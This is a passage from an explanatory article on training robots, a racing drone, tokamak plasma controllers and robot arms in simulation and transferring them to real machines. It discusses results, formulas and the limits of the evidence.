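| OpenAI's block-turning hand, 2018, 6,144 processor cores | 100 years | 50 hours | about 17,500 times |

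OpenAI had already achieved a larger speed-up with a large computing cluster. Rudin and colleagues made a large speed-up available on a single workstation.

Each of their 4,096 robots practiced for only 12 minutes of simulated time. If the run took close to 20 minutes, each simulated robot moved more slowly than a real one would, and the speed-up came entirely from running so many at once. Adding robots helps only up to a point, because the learning algorithm needs about half a second of continuous movement from each robot to connect actions with their consequences. When the researchers added more robots but kept the total data per update fixed, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of movement, and performance eventually dropped sharply.

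The figure of 2,500 also overstates the saving in some cases because it compares amounts of experience. Simulation generates experience so quickly that researchers can use it inefficiently, but a method designed for real hardware, like the one used on Minitaur, can learn from much less.

Unlike Lee's blind robot, Rudin and colleagues' robot used a map of the ground ahead. In simulation it climbed 20 cm steps almost every time. The real robot built its map from laser scans, which contained errors, and the robot became less reliable at high speed, so they limited it to 0.6 m/s.

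### Humanoid robots

Humanoids have more joints to control and need randomization that slows learning further, which had pushed training times back up to several hours. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, brought them down again with one consumer graphics card. Much of the gain came from keeping old experience and learning from it repeatedly, whereas the standard algorithm discards each batch after learning from it.

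The policies were trained with rough ground, delayed actions, varied masses and friction, and in the hardest version a push every one to three seconds. Two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, then walked using these policies. With more computing power, the team also trained the G1 to copy human movements, including a dance of over two minutes. These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates for the real robots.

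Seo and colleagues explain that training time matters even when it is already short, because engineers often have to correct the simulator and retrain many times. If retraining takes 15 minutes, engineers can test several corrections on the robot in one day.

Engineers can also learn the corrections from recordings. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first trained policies that made a simulated G1 imitate athletic movements from videos of people. They ran these policies on the real robot and recorded its movements with motion-capture cameras around the room. Then they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot ended up somewhere different from the real one.

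They trained a network to adjust each command so that the simulated robot would move as the real one had. If s is the robot's state, a is the policy's command, f is the original simulator and Δ is the learned adjustment, the corrected simulator predicts

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Suppose the real motors are too weak for a jump that works in simulation. The network learns to weaken the simulated leg commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump too. The policy then practices in this corrected simulator and learns to compensate for the weaker legs. On the real robot, the engineers remove the network because the real motors are already weak.

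Gao and colleagues tested the idea by treating a second simulator as the real world. After a quarter of a second of replayed movement, the uncorrected and corrected simulators were both off by about 20 mm. After a full second, the error was 81 mm without correction, 38 mm with the learned correction, and 78 mm after system identification, which could adjust only a fixed set of values such as masses and motor settings.

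Real data was much harder to get. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed over 400 recorded movements, but the athletic movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during recording. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a linkage that is difficult to simulate. This reduced the real robot's average position error from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a one-legged balancing move that was not in the recordings. The team compared error before and after the correction on the real robot for only these two movements, and did not test system identification on the real robot.

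Humanoids have also become much faster. In August 2026, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*), compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. It had earlier run 9.39 seconds at the opening ceremony (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026) and then 8.86 seconds (Associated Press via ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). The best time at the previous year's games was over 12 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close*, 2026). In April, another humanoid had finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes under the human record.

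None of these are official athletics records, since the robots ran in their own categories and conditions. They are also weak evidence about simulation, because a sprint time depends on the motors, legs and battery as well as the policy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

### The Swift racing drone

Drone racing pilots steer through a series of gates at over 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three human champions.

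One part of Swift estimates the drone's position from a camera and an inertial sensor. Whenever it detects a gate, it corrects the estimate using a map of the track. The other part, a policy, uses this estimate to choose the total thrust and how fast to rotate.

The simulator combined equations of motion with formulas, fitted to real flights, for the complicated aerodynamic forces on the drone. It imitated the drone's motor-control software closely enough to predict individual motor commands to within 1%. It also simulated the battery, because hard flying draws a lot of power, which lowers the voltage and makes the propellers spin more slowly for the same command.

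The first round of training took 50 minutes on one workstation. The resulting policy then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. From this flight the team fitted two residual models:

- A perception model for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation. Camera images blur at racing speed, so the estimate drifts, and the drift differs from one flight to the next. The team used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate many plausible patterns of drift, and trained the policy on samples of them.
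- A dynamics model for errors in acceleration. These were nearly the same each time the drone was in the same situation, so the model simply looked up the five most similar recorded moments and combined their errors.

The policy then trained in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as in its original training. Another round of recording and correction made almost no difference.

Swift needed more real data than the fifty seconds of flight. The aerodynamic formulas and battery model came from other flight recordings, some of them made on the race track itself. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to the human pilots' week of practice on the same track.

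Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. These results show that a policy trained almost entirely in simulation could compete with champions on a real track. They don't prove that Swift was the better racer, since an evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

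Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. The policy had no information about the other drone. It always flew to minimize its expected time, even with a safe lead, whereas human pilots slowed down when they were ahead.

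Swift's perception system also depends on the track looking as it did during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that changes such as different lighting can make it fail. Human pilots handle such changes well. They can also keep racing after a crash if the drone still flies, which Swift was not trained to do.

The residual models seem to have been essential. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamic forces or position errors, a policy trained with domain randomization couldn't finish a single lap, while Swift finished reliably. The comparison favored Swift, because the tests used errors modeled on the same real flights that Swift had trained on. The other methods did better when the researchers gave them the perception model too, but they still couldn't finish reliably.

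A second set of races suggests that much of the difficulty lies in perception. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that in June 2022, a policy trained for just ten minutes in simulation beat the same three champions in time trials. But the policy got its position from a motion-capture system, which is almost perfectly accurate and isn't available in an ordinary race. More recent work aims to win with simpler sensors, such as the single camera used by the racing system in *MonoRace* (2026).

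### Why simulation works well for these machines

In all these cases, the engineers mostly have to simulate the machine itself. They know its dimensions and weights from the design, they can record how its motors behave, and the machine stays largely the same between trials. The outside world acts on it in only a few ways, through the feet of a walking robot or the air around a drone. Simulating a robot that handles objects also requires a good model of each object.

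A walking robot's contacts with the ground are also short, and a racing drone touches nothing unless it crashes. The robot's foot lands, pushes and lifts off, so an error in the simulated friction affects one step and doesn't carry over to the next.

Small errors also matter less because the policy repeatedly measures the result and corrects it. Suppose a controller removes half of the remaining error in a joint's angle at every step. If the real motor is 20% weaker than the simulated one, each correction removes only 40%. After ten steps, or a fifth of a second at 50 steps per second, 0.1% of the original error is left in simulation and 0.6% on the real robot. A single planned movement with no feedback would stop 20% short.

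Feedback is much less forgiving of delays. Imagine a controller that removes the entire error in one step, which is perfect in a simulator with no delay. If the real robot's measurements arrive one step late, the controller corrects the error from the previous step:

new error = current error − previous error

If the error starts at 1 and the first step makes no correction, the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and the joint never settles. Something like this, but more complicated, probably happened to ANYmal when its simulated motors had the wrong delays. This helps explain why a few minutes of motor recordings helped so much, while the robot could tolerate a 10 kg load that nobody had simulated.

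Finally, success is easy to score, because the simulator can calculate at every moment whether a robot is moving at the requested speed or a drone is getting closer to the next gate. Designing the scoring still takes some human judgment. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to design and tune it for walking. Getting up took about a week, because it was hard to express in numbers that the robot shouldn't slam its legs into the floor.

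### Wear, batteries and unusual ground

Wear has been less of a problem than one might expect. ANYmal's policies kept working through over three months of heavy use, while the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. By contrast, OpenAI's block-turning policy got much worse after its robot hand was upgraded.

Machines working at their physical limits have less room for error. A controller can compensate for a weak motor by commanding more torque, but only up to the motor's maximum. ANYmal's fastest policy used the motors' full torque and speed, and Swift flew close to its limits throughout the race. At those limits, a worn gearbox, a hot motor or a drained battery reduces what the machine can do, and the policy has to account for it. Swift's simulator included battery voltage for this reason. Heat and damage are harder to study because collecting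 the data can destroy the robot, as Gao and colleagues found.

Unusual ground remains difficult for a different reason, which is that touch and vision each have drawbacks as ways of sensing it. A blind robot can cope with surfaces it has never encountered, but it has to touch them first, so it walks cautiously. Lee and colleagues point out that it will also walk off a cliff if told to. A robot that looks ahead can avoid the cliff and move faster, but it can be misled by snow, tall grass or a bad map. Rudin and colleagues planned to combine their fast training with the teacher-student method so that a robot could use its map without relying on it completely.

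## Controlling fusion plasma with few real experiments

Fusion researchers can run far fewer experiments than robotics engineers, who can stand a fallen robot up and try again within minutes. A failed fusion experiment can also damage the machine. The tokamak, the most studied fusion design, is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by magnetic coils. It holds a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which must exceed 100 million degrees Celsius before its nuclei fuse fast enough to be a useful source of energy. Magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls.

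Part of the field comes from the coils and part from an electric current running through the plasma. A control system adjusts the coil voltages thousands of times a second to keep that current, and the plasma's position and shape, on target. A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better, but it is also unstable, and any drift up or down grows exponentially. In one experiment described below, the growth rate was about 1,400 per second, so a drift of 1 mm would become 1 cm in 1.6 milliseconds. A controller that acts 10,000 times a second can make about 16 adjustments in that time.

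Experimental runs, called pulses or discharges, are short, lasting a second or two on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Research groups must also share the machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes testing policies at the end of pulses on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to avoid disturbing other groups' experiments.

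The worst failures are disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and releases its energy into the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent pulses on the Chinese company ENN's machine ended in disruption. Vertical drift caused 77% of these disruptions. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) warns that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, a much larger international tokamak under construction.

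### Training a policy for TCV

Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance, then add separate controllers for the plasma's height, horizontal position and current, and often another for its shape. A new shape requires a lot of redesign. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) replaced all these controllers with a single policy. The policy receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements along with the targets, and sets the voltages for TCV's 19 coils.

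Their simulator, FGE, treats the coils, the metal vessel and the total plasma current as connected electric circuits. To find the plasma's shape, it uses the fact that a plasma is so light that its forces balance almost instantly:

J × B = ∇p

Here J is the current density in the plasma, B is the magnetic field, and ∇p is the pressure gradient, or how steeply the pressure changes from place to place.

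FGE doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma. It takes as inputs the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and how strongly its current concentrates at the center. Nobody knows these values before a pulse, so Degrave and colleagues used domain randomization, drawing new values for each rollout from ranges based on earlier TCV experiments. They also gave the simulated sensors and power supplies realistic delays and errors.

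The score compares each quantity with its target and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A formula then combines these numbers, giving the most weight to whatever is going worst. One version, with equal importance for every target, is

combined score = Σ xᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ e^(αxᵢ)

where xᵢ is the score for target i and α is negative. For example, if the current scores 0.9, the shape scores 0.3 and α is −5, the combined score is 0.33, although the average is 0.6. The policy therefore gains much more from fixing the shape than from perfecting the current.

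Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. The policy has only 50 microseconds to choose each set of voltages, so its network is small and has no memory. A larger network with memory estimated future scores during training, but controlling the real tokamak doesn't require it.

Unlike the robot simulators in the previous section, FGE is much slower than reality. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that one copy takes about five hours to simulate one second of plasma. They used 1,000 copies, which together still needed about 18 seconds per simulated second. But a simulator can run all day, while a tokamak runs for only a second or two at a time. In ten hours, the 1,000 copies can simulate about 2,000 seconds of plasma, or over a thousand TCV pulses, with no risk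 to the machine.

### Keeping the policy where the simulator is reliable

Degrave and colleagues knew that FGE was inaccurate in some conditions. They lowered the score near these conditions, or stopped the rollout and gave it a large negative score. They call this learned-region avoidance.

The team used the same method to avoid a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the policy commands too little voltage, the supply can get stuck at zero. They penalized coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when reversing a current.

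This addresses the problem from the first section, where training favors policies that exploit simulator errors to raise their simulated score. If the penalty for entering an unreliable region always exceeds what the simulator's errors could add to the score, a policy cannot gain by going there. The method requires engineers to know where the simulator fails, and it also rules out any good solutions in those regions. The policy can still come to depend on an error that nobody has noticed.

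### Results on the real tokamak

In each test on TCV, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the policy, which ran without further training. In the main test, the policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm and then reduced the current for a safe shutdown. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm that the team considered reasonable, although the method for reconstructing the plasma's shape is only accurate to about 1 cm.

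Other policies produced more difficult shapes. One held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, which had the growth rate of 1,400 per second mentioned earlier. Another produced a "snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust over more places on the wall. A third kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for the full 0.2 seconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have stabilized the droplets too, but only after a lot of design work. The paper describes individual pulses and doesn't give a success rate.

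### When better simulated scores stop helping

Tracey and colleagues then tried to make the policies faster to train and more accurate. They divided a long pulse into three parts and started some rollouts in the later parts, so the policy could train on difficult steps without first completing the earlier ones. This cut the training time for one task from 40 hours to 10. They also gave the policy a running average of its error in the plasma current. In simulation, this greatly reduced a steady offset that the policy couldn't correct without memory.

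To improve accuracy, they made the scoring stricter, so that even small errors in the plasma's shape lowered the score. They tested each policy with one pulse on TCV.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training and stricter scoring | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

Stricter scoring halved the simulated error, but the real error rose from 0.70 to 0.86 cm. Tracey and colleagues suggest that this happened because the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. The increase could be chance, since each figure comes from one pulse, but the real error clearly didn't halve as it did in simulation.

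Stricter scoring did help with the snowflake, a plasma shape that depends on the positions of two points at which the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section falls to zero. The error in those positions fell from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in simulation and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV, but the real plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the sim-to-real gap is now "close to dominating any remaining improvements in simulation".

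### Newer tests on DIII-D and EXL-50U

Subbotin and colleagues used a simulator that also includes a simplified model of how heat and particles spread. They trained each policy in under 24 hours on 512 processor threads, and the policies controlled DIII-D from the first pulse without further tuning.

The team trained its first policies on simulated plasmas without external heating, which cooled during each rollout. On DIII-D, where the heating was stronger, one of these policies kept the plasma's center in place but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. For later policies, the team multiplied measured temperatures and densities by a random factor and held them constant during each simulated rollout. These policies kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma's center.

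Xing and colleagues controlled only the plasma's height. They built simulators from recordings of individual EXL-50U pulses and updated the equations every 10 milliseconds to follow the changing plasma. To match the real behavior, they had to multiply the simulated height reading by 2.3 for one pulse and 2.6 for another, and add noise.

The policy then held the real plasma steady in more than ten pulses. In seven of them, the team compared it with the usual controller, which had been running for the tenth of a second before the policy took over. Both typically kept the error between 1 and 5 mm, but the policy used less voltage in all seven. In one pulse, the policy was still in control when the plasma current began to fall, a phase the comparison doesn't include. The plasma then behaved less like the simulated one, and its oscillations grew.

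### Learning a predictor from past pulses

Some plasma behavior has no equations that are both fast and accurate. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which releases heat from the plasma and often leads to a disruption. Physics simulations of how it starts are too slow to use during a pulse. Seo, Kim and colleagues therefore learned a predictor from past DIII-D pulses:

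1. They used magnetic sensor recordings to label each moment as stable or tearing.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the plasma's pressure and its likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later. Its inputs were measurements of the plasma, such as temperature and density, and the control settings.
3. They trained a policy with this network as the simulator. Each training step started from a real recorded plasma. The policy chose the heating power and the shape of the plasma's upper part, and the network predicted the result.

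The score R depended on the predicted pressure β, the predicted tearing likelihood T and a limit k:

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

For example, if the limit is 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.0 and a tearing likelihood of 0.4 scores 2.0. If more heating raises the pressure to 2.3 and the likelihood to 0.6, the score drops to −0.1. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure only while the predicted risk stays below the limit.

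Starting from recorded plasmas probably also helped keep the policy in states where the predictor was reliable. Each prediction covered only 25 milliseconds, so errors couldn't build up over a long rollout.

The team tested three limits on DIII-D. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the high-current phase. With 0.2, the most cautious setting, the plasma disrupted. The predictor had predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, but the heating was already at a minimum level set by the control system, so the policy couldn't reduce it. The simulator used for training hadn't included that minimum.

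Before the policy took over, all but one of the session's pulses disrupted. Afterwards, only two did, and one of those had lost control of its plasma current for an unrelated reason. This is promising, but it comes from a few pulses with different settings. The paper also shows that the estimated tearing risk stayed below 0.5 in one pulse, but this is weaker evidence than the plasma's survival because the estimate comes from the same predictor used in training.

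*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) used a learned predictor to choose control settings before each pulse. In a two-hour session on DIII-D, four of eight runs avoided tearing, in conditions where 77% of past pulses had developed it. At the historical rate, four or more of eight runs would avoid tearing about 9% of the time, so the result could be luck.

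Learned predictors also have a sim-to-real gap in their measurements, because researchers can clean up sensor data after a pulse, but a policy has to use rougher estimates during it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a policy steered the plasma's rotation towards its targets on a real tokamak, but steady errors remained. The paper attributes the differences between the policy's simulated and real control actions largely to this mismatch in measurements. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) proposes training on cleaned-up data that has been converted into what the real-time sensors would have shown.

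Data from past pulses is least useful for experiments that nobody has tried. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's records but doubted that the data was varied enough. They had little or no data for new plasma shapes, but they could still simulate those shapes with their equations.

### Preparing for a tokamak that has never run

Newer simulators model some of the physics that FGE leaves out. *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source simulator of how heat, particles and current spread through the plasma's core. It is fast, and because it is differentiable, it can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result. An optimizer can use this information to improve many settings at once instead of testing each one separately.

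*TokaGrad* (2026) extends this approach to a whole pulse, including the change to H-mode, a state in which the plasma holds its heat better. The developers checked TokaGrad against TORAX in a simpler case, and Citrin and colleagues had checked TORAX against an older simulator, RAPTOR. Such checks can catch programming mistakes, but they can miss errors that both simulators share. *TokaGrad* warns that a small inconsistency in one part of a simulator can spread and substantially change the final result.

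The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses TORAX to prepare for SPARC, a tokamak it is building to produce more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the plasma. *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (Google DeepMind, 2025) announces a partnership between the two companies to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts. They are also using reinforcement learning to find ways to spread SPARC's exhaust heat along the wall. Google has invested in CFS. A post on CFS's blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, August 2026), said that SPARC would start operating "in coming months".

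A machine that has never run provides no data for correcting its simulator. Engineers have no past pulses for fitting a residual model or training a predictor, and they have to guess how widely to randomize the plasma's properties.

This is less of a problem for magnetic control. Degrave and colleagues point out that the same equations describe the magnetic behavior of all existing tokamaks, and that engineers can get the coils' positions and electrical properties from the design. Engineers can also test parts before assembly. CFS had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets by August 2026.

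The behavior of heat in the plasma is harder to predict. Google DeepMind plans to calibrate TORAX with data from other tokamaks and with slower, more detailed simulations. But SPARC's plasma will increasingly heat itself as Q, the fusion power divided by the external heating power, rises. About a fifth of the energy from the fusion reactions stays in the plasma as heat, so the plasma provides about a sixth of its own heating at Q = 1 and two-thirds at Q = 10. Data from existing tokamaks should be a much better guide to SPARC's plasma at Q = 1 than at Q = 10.

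CFS also relies on a safety margin. According to Shankland, the company designed SPARC to exceed Q = 10, but its first major goal is only to exceed Q = 1. SPARC could do that with the strongest magnetic field and an ordinary plasma, or with a weaker field and H-mode. It could therefore reach the first goal even if the simulator overestimates its performance by a lot. This assessment comes from the company, which has an interest in sounding confident.

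CFS plans to start with simple pulses and gradually increase the power, so that each stage provides data for the next. The steps have to be small because a simulator can be accurate at low power and wrong at high power, just as the wrong friction value in the first section didn't show up when the model car was driven slowly. For tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions, Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system.

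## Robot arms and the difficulty of simulating contact

A robot arm is no harder to model than a robot leg, but it has to move other objects, and usually nobody has measured how heavy, stiff or slippery they are. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that training in simulation succeeded for walking but works less well for many other tasks.

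Friction is a large part of why contact is hard to simulate. While two surfaces stick together, friction balances the force that would make them slide, up to a maximum of μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing them together. Beyond that maximum the surfaces slide, so a small error in μ can make a simulated object slip when the real one would stick, or stick when the real one would slip.

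Suppose a gripper holds a 0.4 kg mug, which weighs 3.92 newtons, by pressing on each side with 4.5 newtons. The two fingers together can support

2μN = 2 × μ × 4.5

With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5 in the simulator, the fingers can support up to 4.5 newtons, and the mug stays put. If the real μ is 0.4, they can support only 3.6 newtons, so the mug accelerates downwards at 0.8 m/s² and slides 10 cm in half a second.

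In the earlier example of a joint whose motor was 20% too weak, repeated corrections removed almost all of the error. But when friction is 20% too low, the robot drops the mug unless it notices the slip in time and squeezes harder. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, so a camera is a poor guide to how hard to squeeze. Squeezing hard from the start would keep the mug from slipping, but the same grip would crush a paper cup.

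Contact also lasts longer for a robot arm than for a walking robot, which makes new contact with each step. A gripper may hold a plug for a whole task, so if the plug tilts slightly when the robot picks it up, it is still tilted when the robot tries to push it into the socket.

### How simulators simplify contact

Real objects deform slightly wherever they touch. Calculating this in detail is far too slow for most training, so robot simulators usually treat objects as rigid and calculate forces at a few contact points. One common method lets the objects overlap a little and pushes them apart with a spring-like force:

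force = k × overlap

A stiffer spring, with a larger k, gives less overlap but requires shorter time steps. Limiting the overlap to 0.1 mm under a force of 10 newtons requires a k of 100,000 newtons per meter. For an object with a mass m of 0.1 kg, a standard simulation method then becomes unstable if its steps are longer than 2√(m/k), which is 2 milliseconds. Reducing the overlap to 0.001 mm requires steps ten times shorter and about ten times as much computing.

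If a simulator lets two objects overlap by 0.1 mm, the error hardly matters when a robot puts a cup on a table. But the same overlap can let a pin slide into a hole that is slightly too small for it, and training will then reward a policy for forcing the pin in.

Other simulators solve for all the contact forces at once to prevent overlap. For rigid objects, this problem often has many solutions, just as the legs of a four-legged table can share its weight in many ways. The simulator has to pick one, and the choice can affect which contact slips first.

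Simulators may also smooth the abrupt switch between sticking and sliding to make it easier to compute. An object that should be stuck then creeps, and can eventually slide out of a grip that would hold it in reality. Reducing each contact to a single point causes another error. Two simulated fingertips holding a pan's handle cannot stop the pan from swinging around the line between them, whereas real rubber fingertips flatten against the handle and resist the twist.

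### Soft materials and unfamiliar objects

Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, but a towel modeled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500. Any part of the towel can touch any other part, and the simulator also has to model how the fabric stretches, bends and rubs against itself. Tiny differences can determine whether a towel pushed from one side buckles upwards or folds under. The robot needs a different next move in each case, but its camera shows only the top layer.

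A few minutes of motor recordings from the four-legged robot ANYmal improved the simulator for every later walking policy, but measuring one towel accurately would not help much with simulating the next. Robot arms in warehouses and factories face similar variation, handling packages in different positions, groceries of different shapes and cables that bend differently each time. Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulator that captures what determines success in such jobs is labor-intensive.

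### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Many robot arms, like some of the newer robot hands, learn by imitating people who control them remotely. A neural network learns from these demonstrations to produce similar movements when it receives similar camera images. This avoids designing a score, but it takes a lot of human time. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding simulated demonstrations could improve training when there are only a few real ones.

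They used a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, and a humanoid at a table, with 20 for each of three tasks. They then added two kinds of simulated data:

- Matched simulations, which they call digital cousins. These had the same robot, the same goal and the same kinds of objects as the real task, but were not exact copies of the scene.
- Existing simulations, made without the real tasks in mind. For the kitchen arm, these supplied 60,000 demonstrations of 20 tasks.

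A program called MimicGen produced most of the simulated demonstrations. It cut a few human demonstrations, recorded in the simulator, into segments such as reaching for a cup. It then moved the objects, shifted each segment to match their new positions, and joined the segments together. For each humanoid task, it turned 10 human demonstrations into 1,000.

| Real task | Real data only | Plus matched simulation | Plus existing simulation | Plus both |
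|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object from counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Object from counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Closing a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cup from plate to table | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Milk carton to shelf | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Pouring a ball into a bowl | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |

Average success rose from 45.3% with only real data to 83.2% with both kinds of simulation. The door accounts for a good part of the gain, but without it the average still rises from 52% to 80%.

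The proportion of simulated data mattered. Training minimized a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = α × error on simulated data + (1 − α) × error on real data

In practice, α was the probability of drawing each training example from the simulation. On the cup task, α = 0.99 worked best, which means only about 1% of the examples drawn were real. An even split did worse, perhaps because the network saw the same 20 real demonstrations too often. But raising α to between 0.995 and 0.999 cut success from 95% to as low as 60%.

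Adding simulated data also helped the robots handle situations missing from the real demonstrations. The humanoid's real data for the cup task included only a red cup. With other cups and objects, it succeeded 10% of the time when trained on real data alone and 80% when matched simulation data was added. The kitchen arm improved less on new objects, from 33% to 50%.

The simulated images could be imperfect, but the camera's position mattered. With the simulated camera in its default position, success fell from 95% to 70% on the cup task and from 67% to 56% on the sink task.

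Some of these percentages are less precise than they look. Three of the six tasks had only 10 trials per test, and the humanoid got half credit for picking up an object without finishing the task. Maddukuri and colleagues also tested each policy at three points during training and reported the best result. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all three points, the best of three sets of 10 trials would average about 63%. Reporting the best result inflates middling scores more than scores near 100%, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

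The kitchen comparison also took extra human work, since people recorded 100 demonstrations per task in the simulator, twice as many as on the real robot. The humanoid improved too, without this extra work. In a larger humanoid test with four tasks and 200 real demonstrations, success rose from 31% to 76%, and matched simulation still helped when the researchers doubled the real data.

Simulation did not reduce the amount of real testing. Testing each mix of data at three points in training took 354 real trials, more than the 210 real demonstrations used for the six tasks.

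The study leaves the hardest contact problems open. Most of its tasks involve picking up an object and putting it down, and the pouring task uses a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. Maddukuri and colleagues leave precise insertion to future work and say that liquids and soft objects remain hard to simulate accurately.

### Copying real scenes into a simulator

Instead of using a roughly similar scene, engineers can build a simulated copy of the real one, train a policy in it and return to the robot. This is called real-to-sim-to-real training. In July 2026 World Labs, a company that builds AI models of 3D spaces, acquired SceniX, a startup that specializes in it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the process:

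1. Record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
2. Reconstruct the scene in a simulator, using different modeling methods for different materials.
3. Send the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots, with no corrections along the way, and compare how the objects move.
4. Create many variations of the scene, with different lighting, clutter, object positions and physics.
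5. Train a policy on these variations, find out where it fails, and generate more practice for those situations.
6. Run the policy on the real robot.

Step 3 is a demanding check, because the robot cannot hide an error in the simulated physics by correcting for it.

According to World Labs, policies trained this way, with no real training data, worked on several robots. The robots performed five tasks for an hour each without human help, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging cables, and moving test tubes. Cables are soft and stay in contact with the gripper throughout, so handling them is a much harder test of the simulator than moving a cup.

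The post doesn't give the number of attempts in each hour, a success rate for any of the five tasks, or the time it took to build each scene. If a robot moved one test tube every 30 seconds and never failed, it would complete 120 transfers in an hour, which would put its failure rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. But that also assumes that World Labs, which has an interest in the result, didn't pick its best hour.

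"Zero real-world training data" means that the policies learned only from simulation, but the simulators themselves were built from recordings of real robots and objects.

ReSkill, the system from the first section, rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation, which allows an independent comparison. Its programs succeeded in most real trials, but they failed more than twice as often on the real robot as in simulation.

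A simulator may not need to match a scene's appearance if the policy never receives ordinary images. *Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) used AI vision models to find the objects that matter for a task and reduce each to a small set of 3D points. The simulator produces the same kind of points from its object models, with random errors of about 1 cm added to imitate real sensors. Policies trained only in simulation beat earlier methods by 39% on single tasks and by 44% when one policy learned several. With a little real data added to training, the improvements were 61% and 66%.

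Points remove differences in color, texture and lighting, but they carry no information about weight or friction. Haldar and colleagues' method therefore addresses errors in what the robot sees, but not errors in simulated contact.

### Making real practice faster

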